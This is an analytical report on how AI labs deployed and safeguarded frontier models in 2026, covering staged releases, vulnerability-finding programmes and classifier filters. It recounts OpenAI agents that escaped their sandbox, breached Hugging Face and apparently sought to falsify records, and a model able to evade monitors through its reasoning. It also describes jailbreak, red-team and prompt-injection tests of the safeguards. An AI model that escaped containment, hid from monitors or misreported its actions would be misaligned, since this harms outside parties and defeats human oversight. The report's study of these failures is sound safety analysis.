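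External deployment adds many more users, some of whom will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI therefore runs more safety tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools, and publishes a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. After release, it can investigate patterns across several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss.

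Under this scheme, a model first gets broad access to the outside world when employees start using it, which may be well before customers do. When the concern is mistakes by the model itself, its move out of the sandbox matters more than its commercial release.

### Whether the repairs work

One can reasonably argue that the tests served their purpose. They exposed serious weaknesses, and OpenAI repaired its systems, slowed some of its training and published an unusual amount about what had happened. Many industries have become safer by investigating accidents in this way. But the argument holds only if the repairs work, and it offers less reassurance to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

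The September lapse is the best public evidence so far because it was a new event, but that evidence is mixed. Monitors noticed the problem within minutes, whereas in July the agents had been active for eleven days before the alert that led to their discovery. The consequences also appear to have been much smaller. But after two months of work on isolation, an agent reached the internet again, this time because of an ordinary configuration mistake. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

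OpenAI's review of the July incident is weaker evidence. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour, so they may still miss the next incident even if they would have caught this one.

A stronger test is to plant violations without telling the monitoring team and count how many the monitors miss. Without it, a month with no detected violations could mean that the models behaved well or that the monitors failed. The test is more important because the July agents were interested in falsifying their records.

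Deliberate attacks on the sandbox would also help. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out, and its October post lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among their findings. These findings are useful, but they don't show how many holes remain. The evidence for the sandbox's security would be more convincing if repeated attempts with the same amount of computing power found fewer and fewer holes. The company would have to repeat the tests for each stronger model, since it might escape a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

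Stronger isolation also does not change the models' own tendencies. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems and to communicate without permission both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack. Training had encouraged some of the cheating by rewarding it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. To show that this works, it could give them new impossible tasks without the production safeguards, make sure they do not recognise the tasks as tests, and measure how often they still look for a way out of the test environment.

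Most of this evidence would come from OpenAI itself unless outsiders can check it. METR's investigation did not cover the company's planned repairs. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

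## Releasing a model in stages

After a model passes its developer's reviews, the developer may release it in stages, opening it to successively larger groups and checking it or adding safeguards before admitting the next group. There may then be no single day on which the model leaves the laboratory and becomes a product.

Other practices can look like a staged release to someone still waiting for access. In a delay, the company holds the model back from all its customers, so none of them can use the time to prepare. In a capacity-limited rollout, it admits people gradually because it lacks the computing power to serve them all. Google's offer of free access to its Gemini 4 models for scientists is partly capacity-limited, because the company chooses participants by eligibility and capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026).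 In a permanent restriction, the company does not plan to widen access.

A staged release differs from a capacity-limited rollout in what has to change before more people get the model. A company can expand a capacity-limited rollout once it has more chips, whereas in a staged release it waits for safety evidence, better safeguards or other people's preparations. Companies can combine the two, and outsiders usually have to rely on the stated reason, even though citing caution makes a company look better than citing a shortage of chips.

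A company can also restrict one model permanently while releasing its abilities in stages. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available but eventually wanted users to have "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had the right safeguards.

### GPT-2

The first well-known staged release was that of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 and published a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

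Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers to study how convincing people found the generated text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes this work. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the experiment could not show whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had already built and published their own version of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

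*Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had worried mainly about disinformation, but people tried to misuse the later GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. A developer that spends the time between stages preparing for one kind of harm may be unprepared for others. This is a reason to give some real users early access and to host the model, so that the developer can act on what it learns from them. The 2026 releases all involved hosted models.

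### Mythos, Astra and Carbon

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. Before it could release the model more widely, Anthropic needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It planned to test them on a less dangerous Opus model.

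On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, and gave existing partners the more permissive Mythos 5. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, who attributed the timing to greater confidence in "our safety guardrails". A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both models until 1 July. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers.

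OpenAI began with a delay. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it.

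Before release, OpenAI's policy required safeguards against people using Astra for serious attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI planned to release the most advanced hacking abilities more slowly, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

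Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it only to selected cybersecurity teams in its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners by Google's count (KIberblick, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google planned to release it more widely "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback and working on its guardrails (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). On 10 November Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, although consumers had to subscribe to Google's Ultra plan (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

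Carbon thus went from selected defenders to general sale in 13 days. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, also took 13 days, from 30 September to 13 October. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the identical intervals look more like a launch schedule than the outcome of two separate safety investigations. "Feedback" is also a vague condition, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google met it. OpenAI's conditions were much more specific, though the company still decided for itself whether it had met them.

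### The argument for a head start

A model that finds security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. If defenders get it first, they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises defenders "a critical head start" for this reason, and Anthropic justifies Glasswing in much the same way.

The argument for releasing a model in stages has three premises. The early group must be able to use the time, or they will learn of dangers they can't remove. Safeguards must improve enough for the wider release to be safe, or the company will only postpone the harm. Finally, nobody else can reach the same capability first and release it without protection, or the company's restraint will make little difference to attackers.

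### Finding flaws and fixing them

Glasswing offers the best evidence on the first premise, because Anthropic has published figures. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in little more than a month, the company and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

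Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic explained the low number of patches by saying it was still early. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and much of that time remained.

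Six months later the number of fixes was still low, though the sources report different figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, examines Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported another tally, from Anthropic's disclosure programme, in which 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects had confirmed patches.

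The first pair of numbers gives a repair rate of 0.6% and the second about 12%. The lower rate is misleading because it includes flagged flaws that nobody has yet checked and reported to maintainers. The ledger also seems to undercount fixes. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, found 442 published vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and Mozilla's 271 repairs in Firefox alone exceed the ledger's total. Even at the higher rate, most of the open-source flaws in the programme have no confirmed fix after nearly eight months.

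False reports also take up time that volunteers could spend on real flaws. Garrity writes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as minor. This is one project, and the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers than Anthropic's original process did.

Organisations that control their own code did much better. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But the companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. They needed a good tool and staff who could act on its findings, but not exclusive access to the strongest model.

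So the first premise holds for a company like Mozilla but much less for volunteers. Giving maintainers more money might improve the head start more than extending exclusive access would. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at Glasswing's launch, far less than the $100 million in credits for running the model that finds the flaws.

Access was also very unequal. After the June expansion, Glasswing included roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most 0.2% of them. Anthropic defends this by saying it chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

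This is a good reason to start with those partners, since a hospital benefits when someone repairs the operating system it uses. But it benefits only after installing the update, and perhaps nobody in the programme is checking software written specially for that hospital. The early partners also include some of the world's richest companies, which gain a commercial advantage over smaller rivals as well as better security. Google's programme has a similar problem, because applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and those who aren't Cloud customers are directed to become customers.

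### What happens to safeguards in the meantime

OpenAI's figures on Astra are the clearest evidence that safeguards can improve before a release. In tests of whether the models could be talked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals and exclude any surrounding classifiers.

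OpenAI also set traps based on the July attack on Hugging Face. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Most of that work came before any customer had Astra, so it supports delaying a release at least as much as staging it. One safeguard also got weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI reported this and released the model anyway because it judged the overall risk acceptable, without requiring every measure of safety to improve.

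Anthropic changed its position faster. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it said it still had to develop them, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public.

A fairly innocent explanation is that Anthropic may have been close to finishing a broad filter, which is easier to build than a precise one, when it wrote the earlier statements. On 2 June it had said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct everyone else. Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision by passing most requests in risky subjects to an older model. Penn told Nolan that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, although early data showed at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable 5.

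The less innocent explanation is that Anthropic had a financial incentive. Just over a week before the launch, it had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its next most advanced model. Whether the safeguards were adequate depends on how they perform against people who try to get around them, not on Anthropic's incentives. But a company that judges its own safeguards and earns money once it approves them has an obvious conflict of interest, which is one argument for government review before release.

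It is also unclear how much early users help improve the safeguards. Security teams can tell Google where its safeguards block legitimate work, which is useful because defenders and attackers make similar requests. They are less useful for finding out whether the safeguards stop criminals. Google DeepMind checks its partners' backgrounds, requires them to track which employees use the model, and allows only defensive and research work. People who have passed those checks are the least likely to behave like attackers. Developers learn more about attackers by paying people to break the safeguards, which they can do without a staged release.

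### Whether Mythos was really ahead

The third premise is that the developer has something worth holding back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims.

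Schneier's denial is easier to assess if we separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but it claims a larger lead in turning them into working attacks. In an experiment with known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. So Schneier could be right that attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, and Anthropic could still have had a reason to withhold the more dangerous ability to exploit them.

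Garrity doubts the danger for a different reason. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic. This may be because the flaws are of little use to criminals, which would suggest the threat was exaggerated, or because maintainers fixed them in time, which would suggest the programme worked.

Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. He pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and curl, who had no model to sell and said that AI-generated security reports had recently become good. Altman's criticism became much less convincing in September, when OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities for similar reasons.

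### How long the head start lasts

Mythos Preview reached its first partners 63 days before Fable 5 reached the public. Whether the partners' head start was long enough depends on what ended it. The table lists the number of days from 7 April to several events that could have ended it. The estimate for open-weight models uses the six-to-seven-month lag reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

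| Possible ending | Date | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| The 90-day window closes for a flaw reported on the first day | 6 July 2026 | 90 |
| OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 149 |
| Open-weight models catch up, at Epoch AI's estimated lag | 7 October to 7 November 2026 | 183 to 214 |
| Many other companies have Mythos-class models, by Anthropic's June forecast | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | 239 to 421 |

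On its own, 63 days looks too short. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day would have had 27 days of the customary window left when Fable 5 came out. The organisations that joined on 2 June had only a week before the release.

But Fable 5's classifiers were meant to keep the public from using its strongest hacking abilities, so its release ended the head start only over people who could bypass the classifiers. The head start over everyone else lasts until a model with similar abilities is available without such protection.

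Rivals caught up within about five months. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but by September Astra had a perfect score on it. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than Sol. Also in September, a specialised Google model outscored a Claude Mythos model on a test of finding vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. OpenAI and Google both restricted access to these abilities, so the premise of staged release still held, but only because they chose to be careful too, which Anthropic could not have made them do.

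Open-weight models are a more serious problem, because their developers can't restrict access in this way. If Epoch AI's figure for the lag of open-weight models applies to Mythos Preview, these models reached its level in October or early November. By the end of November, Anthropic's programme had confirmed patches for about an eighth of its open-source vulnerabilities. On these figures, partners with their own engineers had time to make many repairs, but the head start probably ran out before most of the open-source flaws were patched.

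Google's 13 days are harder to defend as a head start. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so the typical flaw that a partner found with Carbon on its first day would still have been unpatched when Carbon went on general sale. Google could answer that Carbon's public version has guardrails, and that defenders don't start from nothing with each model. Google DeepMind (2026) announced an earlier cybersecurity model for governments and trusted partners in July, and Fairwind partners had used Argon since September. That answer is reasonable if each new model mostly finds the same flaws faster, but less convincing if it finds kinds of flaw that earlier models missed, which is also when a head start would be most valuable.

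Other people already seem to be finding the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November. Some of this jump may come from updating the records in batches, but Garrity had predicted it, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaws anyway, but it gives less time to the maintainers who were already asking for more.

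## Restricted and permissive versions of the same model

Anthropic's Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, had the same weights as Mythos 5, the model its security partners used. The only difference was a filter on the public version. A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests than the public GPT-5.5. Both methods give approved users a more permissive version, but they can fail in different ways and need different tests.

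### The same request to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to turn a known flaw in a web server into a working attack. A probe, a simple detector like those in OpenAI's internal monitoring, screens all traffic. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this classifier on forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers invented, giving extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

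When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. In the API, a blocked request fails by default and returns a reason, and developers who want Opus 4.8 to answer must set that up themselves. Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity safeguards, so it may also refuse.

The classifiers for biology and chemistry were much broader at launch and sent most requests in those subjects to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. It was now worried that well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research, and it had evidence that the model was good at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions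 are a step in designing gene therapies. Distillation attempts also go to Opus 4.8.

If an approved security company sends the programmer's request to Mythos 5, the same weights process it, but no cybersecurity classifier can block it. Whether the company gets an answer then depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and that training still matters a lot. When Anthropic tested single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The new classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects, and outside those the two products are practically the same.

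"Mythos" also refers to versions with different safeguards. In June, the security partners got a version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept those safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

The protection the hand-off provides depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is than Mythos 5. In a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser from known crashes, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 fully succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, their scores were much closer, at 83.8% and 78.1%. Opus 4.8 completed some high-risk requests, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* goes too far in reporting that it lacks the reasoning ability to do so.

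The practical gap between the public and restricted products has also grown, although the two share their weights in each generation. The restricted product has become better at attacks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, succeeded in 98.0% of the Firefox trials. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the public products, still send cybersecurity requests that trigger their classifiers to Opus 4.8.

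### Training a model to refuse less

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Most people get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme get the same model with classifiers that block less of their work, such as analysing malicious software and checking that a patch works. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, began in May as a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It is meant for jobs such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

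OpenAI changes the filter at the second level, much as Anthropic does, and the model at the third. It says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, not more capable, and does not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

The company published a comparison of how the versions respond to two requests. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly documented flaw. With default access, either a filter flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration and explains how to use it.

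The second request is to try the attack on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help users check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

Neither request contains evidence that the user is allowed to attack the target, so the safety of the permissive answers depends on what OpenAI knows about the person behind the account. OpenAI also chose the comparison's two examples, which illustrate the policy but do not show how reliably the models follow it.

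### How well Fable's filter works

Anthropic reported at launch that hand-offs occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and that an outside bounty programme, which paid people to break the safeguards, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on most or all forbidden tasks, whereas a task-specific one works only on a particular task.

Most of those hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's system card, members of the public made about 100,000 attempts on that model and found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. The competitors could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, whereas a determined attacker with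 a paid account has fewer such restrictions.

Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind conversations, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. The new filter is therefore a large improvement, even if the bounty figure makes the evidence for Fable itself seem more extensive than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak, and the work was still going on when the model came out. The institute warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time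 it took, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it had never promised that nobody could break the filter. It hoped that any remaining jailbreaks would be slow and expensive enough for it to catch people using them. The institute's result is compatible with what Anthropic expected. It also means that the filter cannot be the only barrier, because a criminal group can work on breaking it for more than three days.

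The filter works very well against people who don't disguise what they are doing. Of 410 attempts to build attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome, the classifiers flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns in the exchange. Much of the activity before that point may be harmless reading of code, but some of Fable's work can reach a user before the classifier interrupts it.

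### What the filter costs ordinary users

The average is under 5%, but the rate varies widely between users. A novelist may never be switched to Opus 4.8, while a security researcher or biologist may be using it all day. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable 5 the best model available.

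Fable 5.1 let outsiders estimate how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares scores that Anthropic published for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks whose listed subjects include physics simulation and formal proofs but not cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

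The 5.1-point gap amounts to three or four of the 66 tasks. paddo puts the standard error, a measure of random variation, at about two points for each score and concludes that the gap is real. On those numbers alone the case is borderline, because the difference between two independent scores with that much noise would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than this calculation, because the company could see where its classifiers had fired.

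Scores like these can also overstate the loss. On two other benchmarks, paddo reports, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. That matches what a developer without a fallback experiences, but an app user would have got an answer from an older model, which might have been good enough.

Anthropic has since made its safeguards interfere less with harmless use. According to Anthropic's own figures, as relayed by paddo, the September release made 60% fewer false cybersecurity blocks, and its biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores on a benchmark of scientific tasks for the two models released on 9 November, 74.6% for Fable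 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point gap is very small, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show how much the filter has improved.

### Why most alarms are false

A classifier can be accurate and still interrupt mostly innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 1,000 of one million sessions are malicious. A strict classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. A looser classifier catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

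| Invented example: one million sessions | Strict classifier | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless sessions interrupted, out of 999,000 | 39,960 | 9,990 |
| False alarms for each true one | 42 | 12 |

The strict classifier flags about 4% of all sessions, which would fit Anthropic's "less than 5%". About 98% of its alarms are false because harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

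Loosening the classifier avoids interrupting 29,970 harmless sessions but lets 150 more malicious ones through, or about 200 fewer interruptions for each extra miss. If an interruption costs a user the equivalent of $5 in lost time, loosening is worthwhile only if an extra missed session does less than $1,000 of damage on average. Most malicious sessions probably achieve nothing, but a single successful attack on a hospital could cost millions, so a company might reasonably choose the strict setting.

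A false alarm does less harm when the request is handed to Opus 4.8 than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer, though a slightly worse one. This made the cautious setting Anthropic chose in June easier to justify.

Company figures are hard to compare with the example because "false alarm" has two meanings here. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier blocks something it was not designed to block. An alarm can also be false in the sense that the user meant no harm, as when a classifier works as designed and blocks an honest security tester's request for an attack. Better engineering can reduce the first kind of false alarm, but reducing the second requires knowing who the user is.

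The example also treats each session as a separate person, whereas attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. With the looser classifier, it would take four. Repeated attempts are not fully independent, but because attackers can retry, a company would want to look at an account's history as well as its latest request.

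### One model or two

Anthropic calls Fable and Mythos two configurations of one model. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also treats them as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. This is obviously right for some purposes. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, because the classifiers are separate from the weights. If an engineer accidentally switched off the classifiers, the public would immediately have access to Mythos. Any undesirable behavior the model learned in training is also present in both.

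The opposing argument is based on what people can do with the model. A student who asks Fable for a working attack gets a response from Opus 4.8, a refusal or an error message, and cannot use the abilities that Mythos customers pay for. For the student, Fable is a combination of several models. In tests where an investigator tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, over half the conversations switched to Opus.

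The two versions seem best described as one model in two systems. Claims about theft, or about the worst that the weights can do, concern the model, while claims about what a stranger can do with an account concern the system and are true only while the filter works. The public gets something different from what approved users get, but only because of settings that Anthropic can change without retraining anything.

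GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber are a different case because OpenAI trained one to behave differently from the other. If the classifiers around the public GPT-5.5 failed, the model would still refuse some requests, and its refusals should be stricter than those of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Fable without its classifiers would be left with refusals that Anthropic thinks are sufficient only for vetted customers. OpenAI's method therefore separates the versions more reliably, but it also requires safety tests for a second model. Researchers have also proposed putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules, which would make the versions differ in ability as well as willingness.

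### What a test of one version misses

Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests on Mythos with the safeguards off, which is sensible because the results show the most that the weights can do. It reports no such scores for Fable, reasoning that Opus 4.8 would take over these tasks. That reasoning applies only to users who don't try to hide their purpose. For users who do, the relevant evidence comes from attempts to break the safeguards, and much of that evidence for Fable 5 came from a stand-in.

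Tests of the model's behaviour have a similar gap. Anthropic's main alignment tests use Mythos, the restricted version, without the full set of safeguards. When Anthropic ran about 720 investigations on the complete Fable 5.1 system, the public version, it found the system slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. According to a passage that paddo quotes, the older models that took over answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Those models are also less able to help someone do serious harm, which makes the difference less important.

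paddo finds a stronger version of this effect in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one test the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from those requests. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave directly contained a success. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the system.

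The two models' results are hard to compare because the classifiers send the most suspicious requests to the older model, which may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. To check whether the older model is more vulnerable or just received harder requests, testers could give the redirected requests to the newer model with the classifiers off and count how often the attacks succeed. Either way, a test of Mythos alone would have missed all the successes that came from the fallback.

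Outside testers have the reverse problem, because a test of Fable 5.2 cannot show what an approved organisation can do with the safeguards lifted. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a directory entry for the model, reports finding independent measurements of Fable 5.2 but none of Mythos 5.2. On Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, the Fable column of the benchmark table gives Mythos 5.2's scores for cybersecurity and protein design. The scores are clearly labelled, but someone who buys Fable will not get that performance.

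A thorough evaluation would therefore cover the bare model, the complete public system and the switch between models mid-conversation. Evaluators would also need to repeat it when the fallback model changes, even if the main model's weights stay the same. For example, biology requests now go from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5, which is newer than the model that handled them in June.

### Who gets the permissive version

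When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was planning a broader access programme for Mythos, but Dianne Penn told Axios it had no clear timeline. By November, Anthropic had two programmes. Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program for Mythos 5.2, or for adjusted safeguards on cheaper models such as Opus 5.5. Researchers in biology and medicine apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which in September was open only to organisations in the United States, according to paddo. Organisations that do general software work cannot get access to Mythos.

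Business customers can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests repairs. They receive the model's findings but can't give it their own instructions, so this form of access depends less on knowing exactly who the customer is.

Vetting works by changing the mix of people who send requests. Suppose it reduces the share of malicious sessions from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 (again an invented figure). The strict classifier from the example would then raise about 4,200 false alarms for each true one. Removing the classifier for this group would avoid disrupting much legitimate work and give up very little protection.

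Vetting works only while the vetted person controls the account, and a stolen password is worth much more to a criminal if the account has permissive access. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive security models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their credentials. Organisations can instead declare that their own login system offers equivalent protection. OpenAI also monitors for misuse and ties approval to particular uses, because a verified company may still employ someone who wants to attack a rival.

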